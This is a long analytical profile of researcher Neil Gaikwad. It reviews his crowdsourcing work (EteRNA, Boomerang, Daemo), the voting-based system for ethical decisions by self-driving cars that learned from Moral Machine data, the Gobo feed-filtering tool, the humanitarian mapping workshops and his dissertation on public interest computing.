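# Neil Gaikwad: Career and Research from Stanford Crowd Research to MIT and UNC Chapel Hill

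## Training and the Stanford Crowd Research Collective, to 2017

Snehalkumar "Neil" S. Gaikwad is an assistant professor in the School of Data Science and Society at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he founded and directs the Society-Centered AI Lab. He also has an appointment in the university's Department of Computer Science. Much of his research concerns systems that combine algorithms with the judgments of large numbers of people, and how fairly those systems treat the people involved.

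### Education and early work

Accounts of Gaikwad's training differ slightly. Ramesh (2026), in *Two Indian American scholars win Carolina teaching awards*, a news report in The American Bazaar, lists a Bachelor of Applied Science from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, then master's degrees and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but does not mention Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Gaikwad's own page, *Neil S. Gaikwad*, and the MIT Media Lab's profile, *Neil Gaikwad*, both describe him as an alumnus of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, though neither names a degree from there. He lists a teaching assistantship at Carnegie Mellon's business school in spring 2009 and a job grading for a course in machine learning theory in spring 2010. These jobs place him at the university in both years but do not show which programme he followed.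 He also says he worked as a data scientist in the financial industry before MIT, without giving the employer or the years.

Carnegie Mellon and Stanford jointly ran EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules. RNA is a chain of chemical units that folds back on itself, and programs that predict the folding often get it wrong. Players received a target shape and proposed sequences to fold into it. Each week they voted on the proposals, and a laboratory synthesised the eight favourites and used chemical tests to score each from 0 to 100 on how well it had folded. *RNA design rules from a massive open laboratory* (Lee, Kladwang and colleagues, 2014) describes the results from a community of 37,000. In the first contest, many of the players' designs scored below 70, while every design from NUPACK, a standard program, scored above 90. By the fifth and sixth puzzles, the players'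 median score in the first round was higher than the best score from either of two standard programs. The players had also written down 40 design rules, and the researchers built five of them into an algorithm that outperformed the older programs on new targets.

Gaikwad describes himself on his page as one of EteRNA's "principal creators and founding members". Stanford Medicine's *journal to publish paper by video gamers* (2016) credits the launch, in 2011, to Rhiju Das of Stanford and Adrien Treuille of Carnegie Mellon. Both statements can be true. Gaikwad also lists himself as co-instructor of an EteRNA session for high-school students in 2010, a year before the launch, which supports an early role in the project. The early edition of the 2014 paper names ten authors, not including Gaikwad. He is eighth of eleven in the listing on his page and in the reference list of *Crowd Research*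 (2017), by Vaish, Gaikwad and colleagues. The journal probably amended the author list after first publication.

### Why ratings on crowdsourcing platforms run high

EteRNA's players were volunteers, but Gaikwad's next large project concerned people who do small online tasks for money, such as labelling a photograph or copying a fact from a web page. A crowdsourcing platform is a market for such tasks, and the best known is Amazon Mechanical Turk. A requester posts tasks and pays workers to do them. If the requester rejects the result, the worker gets nothing and, on Mechanical Turk, has no way to contest the decision.

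Workers and requesters are strangers, so both rely on scores. A worker has an acceptance rate, the share of past submissions that requesters accepted, and some sites let workers give requesters star ratings. These scores carry little information. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues noted in *Boomerang*, a paper presented in 2016, that acceptance rates on Mechanical Turk are often above 97% whatever the quality of the work. They argue that honest criticism creates trouble for the rater and brings no benefit. A requester who rejects poor work has to deal with complaints, and a worker who discovers that a requester is unfair is already halfway through the task. People also inflate ratings because they fear retaliation or do not want to shut somebody out of the market. Requesters who cannot tell good workers from bad then offer low pay to cover their risk, and workers respond with less care. Economists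 call this spiral a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 article.

### How the collective worked

The team behind that paper, the Stanford Crowd Research Collective, consisted of online volunteers working under the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein. They designed and studied their own crowdsourcing platform, Daemo. The project was one of three run this way. The other two dealt with computer vision and with the "wisdom of crowds", the accuracy of many people's pooled guesses.

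The organisers advertised on social media and mailing lists and accepted everyone who signed up. As Vaish and colleagues describe it, the professor in charge set a weekly milestone that would take five to ten hours, such as interviewing some Mechanical Turk workers, commenting on a set of papers, proposing an experiment or writing a piece of software. Participants had about six days to work on it, alone or in teams, and talked on the chat service Slack. They then commented and voted on one another's submissions. The organisers had first tried anonymous reviews, but found them needlessly negative and switched to signed ones. The professor read the favourites, discussed them with some of their makers in an hour-long video meeting that everyone could watch, and announced the next milestone. For work that needed coordination more than ideas, such as building a feature or drafting part of a paper,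 one participant took charge for the week. The process resembles EteRNA's, except that participants also helped to decide the research question.

Credit was the hard part. Participants wanted authorship and letters of recommendation, and no professor could follow what hundreds of people had done. So each participant privately divided 100 points among the others. A plain sum of the points would have been easy to game. The organisers instead used a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, in which a vote counts for more if the voter has a high score too. The calculation runs in rounds, and in each round the score of participant *i* is:

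score(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum, over all participants p, of score(p) × C(p, i)

Here N is the number of participants, C(p, i) is the share of p's points that went to *i*, score(p) is p's score from the previous round, and d is a constant, typically 0.85. A participant who receives no points keeps only the small first term and has little to pass on. The members of one large team, who had rarely worked with anyone else, gave nearly all their points to their own leader. Raw totals placed that leader second in the author order, but PageRank placed them fifth. Vaish and colleagues also compared the scores with activity logs. Raw points went disproportionately to people who sent many chat messages, while PageRank weakened that link and gave more credit for contributing code and leading a milestone. The professor and the milestone leaders then set a cutoff for authorship, and participants below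 it were listed in the acknowledgements.

Most participants thought the author order produced by the secret ballots was fair, with a median answer of 4 on a five-point scale. But people complained about their own rank or someone else's, and a few accused each other in public. One participant objected to those who turned up two days before a deadline, talked a lot on Slack and got onto the author list.

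Across the three projects, 1,697 people from 62 countries signed up, 74% of them from institutions that Times Higher Education ranked below 500th in the world for research. In the Daemo project, 15% of the people who signed up were still active after ten weeks, or 29% of those who had ever posted on Slack. In all three projects, the most common reason people gave for leaving was that they could not catch up after exams. Those who stayed did gain access to research publishing. On each of the collective's two full papers, 57% or 58% of the authors came from institutions ranked below 500th, compared with 11% or 12% on other papers at the same conferences. The effect on careers is harder to judge. Among 33 people who had received a recommendation letter and answered a survey, 21 had an offer from a university or an employer, but these were some of the most committed participants, and the survey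 had no comparison group.

### Boomerang

The Daemo volunteers spent their first weeks interviewing workers and requesters. Workers felt disrespected by low pay and unreasonable rejections, and requesters did not trust the results. These complaints shaped the first paper, Gaikwad's *Daemo*, a short 2015 piece with 70 authors. The group then wrote a longer paper with 50 authors, which a conference rejected mainly for trying to cover too many lines of research at once. The volunteers split it into parts, one of which was *Boomerang*, with Gaikwad as the first of 37 authors.

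Boomerang's central idea, incentive compatibility, comes from game theory. Rules are incentive compatible when people do best by reporting truthfully. A standard example is the sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding below one's true valuation risks losing a bargain, bidding above it risks overpaying, and neither changes the price a winner pays, so the honest bid is best whatever the others do. Ordinary ratings lack this property because their consequences fall on someone other than the rater, and Boomerang makes some of those consequences fall on the rater.

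In Boomerang, requesters and workers rate each other 1, 2 or 3, for below, meeting or exceeding expectations. When a requester posts new tasks, the workers whom that requester rated 3 get them first. A requester who gives a careless worker a 3 out of kindness will therefore get that worker back ahead of better ones. Boomerang opens the tasks to the next group only when the first group loses interest. It measures interest by dividing the number of tasks completed in the latest period by the highest number completed in any equally long period since it last widened access. The next group gets access when this ratio falls to a set level, such as 0.3. At that level, if the first group finished 50 tasks in its best hour, the tasks would open to the next group once the pace had dropped to 15 an hour. If a requester has never rated a worker, Boomerang uses the worker's average rating from other requesters.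 Newcomers start at 1.99, just under the middle, so that a first bad rating does not keep them from getting work, and recent ratings count more than old ones.

Rating requesters accurately saves workers time. Workers spend much of the day searching through thousands of tasks for fair ones, and Boomerang orders each worker's task feed by that worker's own ratings. Tasks from requesters the worker rated 3 go to the top, and tasks from those rated 1 go to the bottom. Other workers' average ratings break ties and fill in for missing ratings. A worker who overrates a bad requester will keep seeing that requester's tasks.

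Boomerang also shows each worker an estimate of how often a requester rejects work from people like them. It divides the rating scale into six bands, then combines the requester's rejection rate for this worker with the rate for everyone else in the same band, giving more weight to the worker's own history. A requester who accepts everything will attract people looking for easy money, while one who rejects too much will drive good workers away. The designers avoided a single overall rate because a requester could then hide unfair rejections of a few excellent workers among many easy acceptances.

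Gaikwad and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, 35 requesters rated workers on their results from three tasks, with seven workers per task. The control group had plain buttons such as "I like this". The Boomerang group's buttons explained the effect of each rating, and a top rating made a worker twice as likely to appear in the next task. Afterwards, every requester privately picked the best of three workers ten times, and these choices had no consequences. The researchers treated the choices as the requesters' real opinions. The earlier ratings predicted 3.9 of the ten choices in the control group and 4.6 in the Boomerang group. The control group gave an average of 15.2 top ratings out of 21, compared with 8.7 in the Boomerang group.

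The baseline for these scores is 3.3, which a requester would get by giving everybody the same mark, since each choice has three options. Ordinary ratings barely beat that. Boomerang's ratings beat it by about twice as much, a real gain, but still matched fewer than half of the choices.

In the second experiment, the roles were reversed, and 42 Mechanical Turk workers rated seven requesters after doing fourteen tasks for them. To give the workers a reason to care about their task feed, the researchers announced a timed second round with many more tasks, then let everyone skip it with full pay. Ratings predicted 4.5 of the ten private choices in the control group and 5.6 in the Boomerang group. Top ratings fell from 3.5 to 3.0 out of seven, so the ratings became more informative without becoming much harsher.

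The remaining two experiments tested the display of rejection rates. In one, twelve requesters accepted or rejected titles that workers had written for sets of search queries, and the researchers compared these decisions with labels that independent raters had already agreed on. Requesters who had read how workers would see their rejection rates matched the labels 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. In the other experiment, 40 workers had fifteen minutes to earn as much as they could from requesters with randomly assigned rejection rates. They completed 180 tasks, 75% of them for requesters with a rate of 3% or less. Workers did not favor the lower of the remaining rates. Requesters who rejected 10–20% of work got 11% of the tasks, and those who rejected 40–60% got 14%.

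The first two results are unlikely to be flukes, even with so few people. The differences are large relative to the spread within each group, and each would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The comparison of twelve requesters is much more fragile, since one or two unusual people could change the result. A bigger worry is that the first experiment had hardly any of the social pressure that Gaikwad and colleagues blame for inflation, because the workers had finished before the requesters arrived and could not complain about a low mark. It shows that people rate more sharply when their ratings affect them and the pressure is weak, but not whether they would do the same on a live market where workers can send angry messages. Gaikwad and colleagues argue that their test, if anything, understates the effect, because participants with no future on the platform have less reason to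 rate carefully. They also concede that some of the effect may be due to novelty, which only a longer study could determine.

Boomerang is also not incentive compatible in the strict sense. Proving that it was would require specifying everyone's payoffs and showing that honesty is the best policy whatever others do, or at least when everyone else is honest. Gaikwad and his coauthors consider that impossible for a system in which people have so many motives, so they offer measured behaviour instead. This seems reasonable for interface design, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The experiments show that ratings became more informative on average, but some users may still gain nothing from honesty. The coauthors give two examples, a requester who will only ever post one task and a worker who does not expect to see the requester again. They call the design a strong nudge. Gaikwad returned to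 it years later in his MIT dissertation, *Public Interest Computing*.

### What became of Daemo

Two companion papers addressed other causes of poor work. *Prototype Tasks* (2017), by Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, attributed poor work partly to requesters who write confusing instructions, and proposed that three to seven workers try every new task and comment on it before launch. Seven requesters compared results without knowing which version of a task had produced them. They preferred results from the revised tasks 51 times and results from the originals 31 times.

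Gaikwad was third author of *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage et al., 2016), which describes a system that let workers manage their own reputations. Each worker's level depended on anonymous reviews from workers one level up. In a two-week experiment with 300 workers, these reviews predicted accuracy on tasks with known answers better than Mechanical Turk's acceptance rates did.

By 2017 Daemo was in private beta, and the group was still working towards a public launch. *The Daemo crowdsourcing marketplace* (2017), a conference demonstration with Gaikwad as first author, presented Boomerang and Prototype Tasks as the platform's two building blocks. Vaish and colleagues mention that a paper built on data from Daemo's workers won a dataset prize at a 2016 conference on language processing. Gaikwad writes on his page that Daemo helped create SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of questions for testing how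 well computers read, and this is presumably the same work. He also lists the platform's open-source code and a citation in a 2018 report by the International Labour Organization, but no public launch.

Gaikwad writes that he led the open-source development of Daemo and was one of its principal creators. The papers do not specify who designed, coded or wrote what, so the claim about development rests on his word, though the bylines offer some independent support. He is first author on the two Daemo papers and on Boomerang and Prototype Tasks. The group derived author order from its members' votes, so his position suggests that the other volunteers thought he had done a great deal. It does not make the ideas his alone. Vaish and colleagues traced Boomerang to complaints about trust and quality that many participants had submitted in the first weeks, and Bernstein chose which suggestions to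 carry forward. Gaikwad is second author on *Crowd Research*, where he is already listed with the MIT Media Lab.

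## The voting-based system for ethical decisions, 2017–2018

Gaikwad had moved to the MIT Media Lab by the summer of 2017, and possibly earlier. On 10 July 2017, he and four colleagues taught a conference tutorial in Germany on running experiments with large online crowds. The slides, *Crowdcomputing and Citizen Science for Large-scale Experiments* (Gaikwad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2017), include his MIT email address. The lab's page for the tutorial lists him in Scalable Cooperation, the research group that Iyad Rahwan headed (MIT Media Lab profile, *Iyad Rahwan*). A later MIT Media Lab list of the group's members omits Gaikwad, but it also omits Edmond Awad, who published several papers with Rahwan in those years, so the list is weak evidence that Gaikwad was not a member.

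Gaikwad spent only part of his doctorate in the group. Evers (2019), in *Neil Gaikwad has been honored with the 2019 Karl Taylor Compton Prize*, describes him as a doctoral student in Space Enabled, and the MIT Media Lab's profile of him lists only a third group, Responsive Environments. According to the MIT Media Lab's *2018 GSC Graduate Teaching Award*, he won that award as a teaching assistant for a course in quantitative methods for social science.

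### Two papers from the Moral Machine

Rahwan, Awad and Sohan Dsouza were among the researchers behind the Moral Machine, an MIT website about self-driving cars. A visitor sees a car whose brakes have failed and chooses which of two groups will die. In one example, the first group is crossing the road on a green light and includes a female doctor and a cat, while the second is inside the car and includes a girl, a male executive and an elderly couple. A session has 13 such dilemmas. Press coverage and videos by popular YouTube commentators drew many visitors. Gaikwad and colleagues told their tutorial audience that by July 2017 the site had 3.2 million users and 30 million decisions.

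Two papers used these answers. The first was *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at an artificial intelligence conference in 2018. It proposes a way for a machine to decide such dilemmas itself. *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in *Nature* in 2018, studies how people judge them. Its eight authors include Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, but not Gaikwad.

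Of that paper's seven authors, Ritesh Noothigattu, Pradeep Ravikumar and Ariel Procaccia worked at Carnegie Mellon, and Gaikwad, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan worked at the Media Lab. Gaikwad is listed second, but the paper has no statement of who did what. The theory extends earlier work by Procaccia and Ravikumar on combining rankings, and the data came from the MIT group. Gaikwad writes on his page that he built the system "along with his colleagues", which fits this record.

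### From individual answers to one decision

Philosophers have argued over ethical principles for centuries, so programmers have no agreed list to give a machine. Noothigattu and six colleagues proposed combining people's opinions instead, using computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Other researchers had already suggested applying that field to ethics, and one group had raised the idea of letting models of people's moral values vote. Noothigattu's team turned the suggestion into a working system with four steps: collecting data, learning a model of each voter, summarising the models, and choosing an outcome.

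For the first step, they used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, an average of 14 each. They described every outcome with 23 numerical features. One indicates whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Twenty more count the victims of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes or dogs, and the last is the total number of victims.

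In the second step, the system estimates how much each feature matters to each voter. It gives voter *i* a list of weights, β*ᵢ*, with one weight per feature. Multiplying each feature of an outcome *x* by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, written β*ᵢ* · *x*. People are not perfectly consistent, so the voter's utility for the outcome, meaning how acceptable they find it at a given moment, varies around this score. The model assumes that it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the score as its mean and a variance of ½. The probability that voter *i* prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then:

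P(x preferred to z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here Φ converts a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one gives about 84%. The system looks for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable. This calculation is fast enough to repeat for 1.3 million people.

A car with failed brakes has a fraction of a second to act and cannot run 1.3 million models. The third step therefore replaces them with a single model whose weights are the average of everyone's weights. Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred a model that reproduced the population's distribution of rankings as closely as possible, but found no straightforward way to compute one. They chose instead to match the average utilities, and proved that averaging the weights does this best.

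The last step takes place during the emergency, when the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. The paper limits the vote to cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

### Why the choice of voting rule drops out

Picking the highest score does not look like an ordinary election, in which the same ballots can produce different winners under different voting rules. Plurality counts only first-place votes. The Borda count gives points based on each option's position in a voter's ranking, and Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats head to head.

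Theorem 4.1 removes this difficulty for the summary model by showing that the outcome with the highest mean utility wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which ballot, and a neutral rule ignores the names of the options. Under a monotonic rule, moving an option up on some ballots can never turn it from a winner into a loser or help a losing rival to win. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all have these properties.

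The proof compares two options, *a* and *b*, where *a* has the higher mean. Because the bell curves all have the same width, any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Suppose some rule picked *b* and rejected *a*. Take the surplus ballots that rank *a* above *b* and swap the two options on them. This only moves *b* up and *a* down, so *a* must still lose. But the new set of ballots is the old set with *a* and *b* swapped, so a neutral rule would now have to pick *a*. This contradiction shows that no such rule exists.

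A second theorem concerns consistency. Under the Borda count, removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins, but removing u and v makes y the winner. A car that behaved like this would make inconsistent choices from one emergency to the next. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that applying the Borda count or Copeland's rule to their summary model prevents this.

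Both theorems apply to the summary, not to the 1.3 million separate models behind it. To see the difference, suppose that outcomes vary on only two features. A 60% majority cares only about the first, with weights (1, 0), and a 40% minority cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The average weights are (0.6, 0.4). If one outcome is one unit better than another on the first feature and one unit worse on the second, its score is higher by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the majority's choice wins. If it is instead two units worse on the second, its score is lower by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the minority's choice wins.

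In the second case, averaging picks the second outcome because the minority's preference is stronger, but a vote among the same people would pick the first. By the formula above, 84% of the majority and 2% of the minority would choose the first outcome, which is 51% of everyone. The system therefore only approximates a vote, and its authors had to measure how closely.

### What the tests measured

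Noothigattu and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew every voter's true weights. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, they compared the winner computed from the true weights with the winner computed from the weights the system had learned. The two winners matched in 84.3% of cases when each voter had answered 30 questions, and in 92.4% when each had answered 100. With 20 features and 30 questions, the winners matched in 74.6% of cases. In a later simulation, they tested the averaging step alone, and it chose the right winner in up to 93.9% of cases.

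The Moral Machine data allowed them to test only the averaging. They drew voters at random, generated rankings from those voters' models, and found the Borda winner. In 3,000 test cases, the summary model picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so conflicts like the one in the invented example were rare.

These high figures show that the summary agrees with the individual models, but not that those models agree with the people, because nobody knows which outcome 1.3 million real voters would have chosen together. The simulations give some reason for doubt, since the real data has more features than the hardest simulation and half as many answers per voter. Errors in individual models partly cancel out in a large group, though mistakes that many visitors share would not. Doubling the simulated voters to 40 raised the 84.3% to 89.3%, and the Moral Machine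 had far more voters.

The shortage of answers creates another problem, which the paper does not discuss. With 14 answers and 23 weights, many sets of weights will usually fit a voter's answers perfectly, and the fitting formula then favours ever larger weights. A voter with large weights has more influence on the average, even if their size reflects the fitting and not the strength of the voter's feelings. In criticising a parallel project on kidney donation, the paper points out that a 0.9 probability of preferring a young patient to an old one does not mean society values the young patient nine times as much. Yet the paper's own averaging also treats numbers estimated from choices as a measure of how much people care.

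Later work reduced the shortage. The revised paper describes a 2018 model by Kim, Awad, Rahwan and others, which assumes that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help to estimate everybody else's weights. It predicted Moral Machine answers more accurately. Noothigattu and Procaccia also helped to apply the voting approach to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees were the voters. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted individual choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Gaikwad did not co-write the paper on either project.

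### Minorities and strategic voters

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon, examined the averaging step more critically in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They asked how often a minority gets its way. They assumed that there are two groups, that everyone within a group has the same views, that the groups' weights have the same overall size, and that the difference between the options in a dilemma is equally likely to point in any direction.

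The invented example fits these assumptions. The groups disagree whenever one outcome is better on the first feature and worse on the second. If the weights are drawn as arrows, the groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, and the average lies 34 degrees from the majority's arrow and 56 from the minority's. The minority wins 34/90, or about 37%, of the contested cases, which is less than its 40% share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more often. In the example they disagree in half of all cases. If they disagreed in five cases out of six, the same calculation would give a 40% minority about 26% of the contested cases, and a 20% minority only about 6%.

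This is unfair if the standard is proportional influence, but few elections with a single winner meet that standard. In a simple majority vote between two outcomes, a minority that always voted the same way would lose every contested case, so honest averaging treats it better than ordinary voting does.

The results on dishonest voters are more damaging. Feffer and colleagues let each group report any weights of the same overall size, and prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority's report. In the example, the minority reports its true weights, (0, 1). The majority pretends to dislike the second feature and reports about (0.75, −0.67). The average is then about (0.45, 0), which ranks outcomes exactly as the majority's true weights do. The minority cannot do better with any other report, so neither side has a reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium, and whenever one exists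 here, the majority wins every contested case. If the groups are close in size and nearly opposite in their views, no equilibrium exists in which each side settles on one report, because one side can always gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues also argue, more informally, that group members need not coordinate, as long as they know the groups' sizes and where the average lies.

Moral Machine visitors had little reason to lie, since they answered single dilemmas, could not report weights directly, and knew of no car that would act on their answers. That would change if a manufacturer announced that it would use such a poll, because organised groups would then have something to gain from answering dishonestly. Noothigattu and colleagues did not analyse this possibility, although Gaikwad's earlier system, Boomerang, was designed to give people a reason to rate honestly.

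The obvious replacements also have faults. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in the two-group model, but the majority then wins every contested case, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 40% minority wins 40% of contested cases on average, but economists have long found the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. Feffer and colleagues do not recommend either method as a full solution. They doubt that any formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and also want the people affected to have ways to debate their differences.

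### Popular preference as a ground for ethics

A more basic objection is that even in a perfectly fair count, majority preference does not make an action right. For example, the Moral Machine's features include the victims' gender, profession and physical fitness. If enough visitors valued executives above other people, the average weights would favour executives. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether such traits should count in deciding who lives, and concede that the choice of features may be contentious. They also note that the dilemmas leave out the probability and degree of harm, which a real car would have to consider.

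"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" defends voting mainly on the grounds that agreed ethical principles are lacking and a machine in an emergency has to do something. It presents the vote as a fallback. If ethicists or legislators settle on a principle, engineers could add it to the system, and the vote would decide only the remaining cases. The paper also cites an argument that combining many people's views could produce better moral judgments than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

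Disagreement among philosophers shows that a designer needs some procedure for hard cases, but not that the procedure should be averaging the opinions of website visitors. Many of these visitors came through the press or YouTube, and they were not a representative sample of any society. Combining opinions also removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person, so a widely shared prejudice would remain. A legislature could forbid the use of gender or profession, and the design would allow for that, but the protection would then come from the law, not the vote.

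Gaikwad still presents the project as a substantial part of his work. On his page, he lists it under "AI Alignment", describes it as a system that learned from 1.3 million people, and notes that a 2018 policy report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, cited it. He lists a journal version as under revision. In the abstract of his 2024 dissertation, however, he names five other systems as examples of his approach and does not mention this one. He describes those five as designed with communities, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors supplied answers but had no part in designing the voting system.

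## Public Interest Computing and the MIT doctorate, 2018–2024

By the time he became a Facebook Fellow in 2019, Gaikwad had joined Space Enabled, according to an MIT Media Lab notice. This Media Lab group applies satellites and other space technology to development and environmental problems. The engineer Danielle Wood heads the group and advised his dissertation. The lab's workshop announcement, *Data-driven Humanitarian Mapping and Policymaking* (2020), also lists him there. Space Enabled therefore came after Scalable Cooperation. His time in Responsive Environments is harder to place because the lab's profile of him gives no dates. The profile mentions his job in North Carolina, so that group may have been his last formal affiliation at MIT.

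Besides the Facebook Fellowship, he received the Karl Taylor Compton Prize, MIT's highest award for students, in 2019, a year after the teaching award. He kept teaching until the end of the doctorate. In autumn 2023 he was a teaching assistant for a course on AI, decision-making and society with 212 students. Gaikwad reports student ratings between 6.5 and 7 out of 7 for his MIT classes. Two biographies from these years, one for a 2023 talk and one in MIT Media Lab's *Neil Gaikwad recognized by MIT and University of Chicago*, credit him with a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, though he probably supplied both texts himself.

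### Gobo

One project from these years, Gobo, let people set the filters on their own social media feeds. A small team developed it at the Media Lab's Center for Civic Media, which Ethan Zuckerman directed. Its website, *Your social media. Your rules*, called it "an experiment, not a startup". Platforms such as Facebook and Twitter choose which posts each user sees, aiming to keep people on the site and sell their attention to advertisers. *Who filters your news* (Zuckerman, 2017) gave this as a reason for building Gobo.

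In *Gobo*, a short conference paper, Bhargava, Chung and colleagues (2019) describe how the system worked. Gobo fetched posts from a user's accounts through the platforms' interfaces for outside programmers, analysed each one with a set of tools, and showed them all in a single feed. Facebook's interface gave access only to public pages, so friends' private posts never reached Gobo. Users set rules with sliders and switches, and most rules hid posts. The rudeness rule used Perspective, a program that scores the toxicity of a text, and the slider set which scores led Gobo to hide a post. Other rules dealt with seriousness, gender, obscurity and brands. The politics rule instead added posts from accounts that the team had sorted into the American left, right and centre with the help of a report on the 2016 election.

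Users could still access hidden posts. Gobo collapsed each one and labelled it with the icon of the rule responsible, and a separate view listed them all. Added posts had a green bar. Clicking "Why am I seeing this?" flipped a post over like a card to show how each rule had assessed it.

A user could decide how much rudeness to tolerate, for example, but Perspective's scores still determined what counted as rude. The team planned to let users write their own rules in a later version.

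More than 7,000 people had registered for Gobo by the time of the paper. The team sent all registered users a survey and received 137 responses, a rate of about 2% if there were then close to 7,000 users. Two researchers sorted the comments independently. Their agreement was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Bhargava and colleagues call that good, though it would be moderate by a common rule of thumb. About 65% of the respondents' biggest complaints about social media feeds concerned a lack of control, and regaining it was their main reason for trying Gobo. They also found that Gobo explained their feeds more than they had expected. One wrote that it had made them "more reflective about what is showing up".

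A bigger problem is that people who sign up for a tool that promises control over their feeds probably already resent the lack of it, so the 65% is weak evidence about ordinary users. The paper also has no data on which rules people switched on, how long they kept using Gobo, or whether their reading changed. Bhargava and colleagues present the survey as a pilot and acknowledge that its population was limited. Their paper lists its eight authors alphabetically and credits them equally, so Gaikwad's third place doesn't indicate his role, but he was one of three corresponding authors.

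### Humanitarian mapping

Gaikwad co-organised workshops on humanitarian mapping, which uses satellite images, phone locations, surveys and social media to estimate where people are in need or in danger. When a model rates a village as prosperous from satellite images, the residents usually cannot look up that estimate, even if it decides whether they get help. Gobo's users, by contrast, could look up what an algorithm had hidden from them.

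The workshops took place at KDD, a large annual conference on data mining. *Data-driven Humanitarian Mapping and Policymaking* (Gaikwad, Iyer et al., 2022) traces the idea to conversations in 2019 among Gaikwad, Shankar Iyer of Facebook, Alex Dow and Carlos Castillo. Gaikwad and Iyer chaired the first workshop in 2020 with Yu-Ru Lin, of the University of Pittsburgh and Facebook, and Dalton Lunga, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Gaikwad led the initiative, including the third workshop in 2022. By then the series had attracted 50 papers and software tools and more than 200 participants.

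To show the scale of the need, the organisers cited United Nations estimates that 235 million people would require humanitarian help in 2021 (*Proceedings of KDD 2020 Workshop on Data-driven Humanitarian Mapping*, 2021) and 274 million in 2022. They argued that data scientists worked on humanitarian problems in isolation from the people who make policy or deliver aid, and that biased data could deepen the inequalities that aid is meant to reduce.

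The 2021 programme, which Gaikwad, Iyer and colleagues (2021) edited as *Data-driven Humanitarian Mapping*, includes a clear example of such bias. In *Under the Radar*, Lukas Kondmann and Xiaoxiang Zhu estimated poverty and access to electricity in Indian villages from the brightness of their lights at night. They then checked whether the estimates were as good for scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, two official categories of historically disadvantaged communities, as for other groups. Because villages differ in many ways, a raw comparison would mislead, so Kondmann and Zhu used propensity score matching, which compares members of a group with non-members who were about as likely to belong to it, judging by their other characteristics.

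The models overestimated poverty and underestimated electricity in scheduled-tribe villages, and did the opposite in scheduled-caste villages. A government that used such a map to distribute poverty relief would therefore tend to give scheduled-caste villages too little, and the national average accuracy could hide the problem.

Other contributors worked on tools for relief itself. Karla Saldana Ochoa and Tina Comes trained a model on more than 200 disasters to predict deaths, damage and the number of people affected. They reported 62% accuracy, which is too low for an agency to rely on the model alone. Another paper proposed tracking crop pests through the questions farmers ask by telephone, which would cost less than sampling fields by hand. Gaikwad mainly brought the researchers together and edited their work.

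### Farmers and climate shocks

His own research in this area concerned farmers. INK's profile of him, written for a fellowship he received in 2019, describes work to help marginalised farmers and policymakers cope with weather disasters and failing institutions. In 2021 he gave a talk at Harvard on using "participatory policy", a phrase from the talk's title, to make agricultural markets fairer under climate shocks.

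In a talk at the University of Washington on 28 November 2023, Gaikwad argued that advanced AI, including large language models, often fails to reach the billions of people struggling with poverty and climate change, and that researchers should direct more of their work at public policy. He listed four causes of problems in mainstream designs: changing norms, biased algorithms, shifts in the data, and the legacy of colonial rule. Climate change can cause such data shifts, so a model trained on thirty years of monsoons may misjudge the next one. He proposed building social and ethical values into systems from the start, giving priority to marginalised communities and working with local partners.

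In the same talk, he attributed more than 300,000 farmer suicides to market failures. The abstract does not mention a country, but the number is close to official counts for India since 1995. Those counts do not show how many deaths better-functioning markets would have prevented, because illness and family conflict also contribute to suicides. The case for protecting farmers from crop failure and debt holds even if market failures did not cause every death.

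### The dissertation

In his September 2024 dissertation, *Public Interest Computing*, Gaikwad uses the title phrase to mean designing algorithmic systems with communities around social and environmental values. The goal is what he calls societal-machine alignment, in which algorithmic systems agree with the values of a society, whereas the more familiar aim is to make a system do what its individual user wants. He offers a "pluralistic design language", a shared vocabulary for building systems that have to serve several values at once.

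The theory draws on planning and on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges development by what people are able to do and be. For example, a farmer with a well and a line of credit can respond to an accurate drought warning by switching crops, but a farmer with neither cannot. A designer who measured only how many farmers received the warning would miss this difference. Gaikwad's interest in the approach goes back at least to 2018, when he gave a talk on a "capability-based" view of market design.

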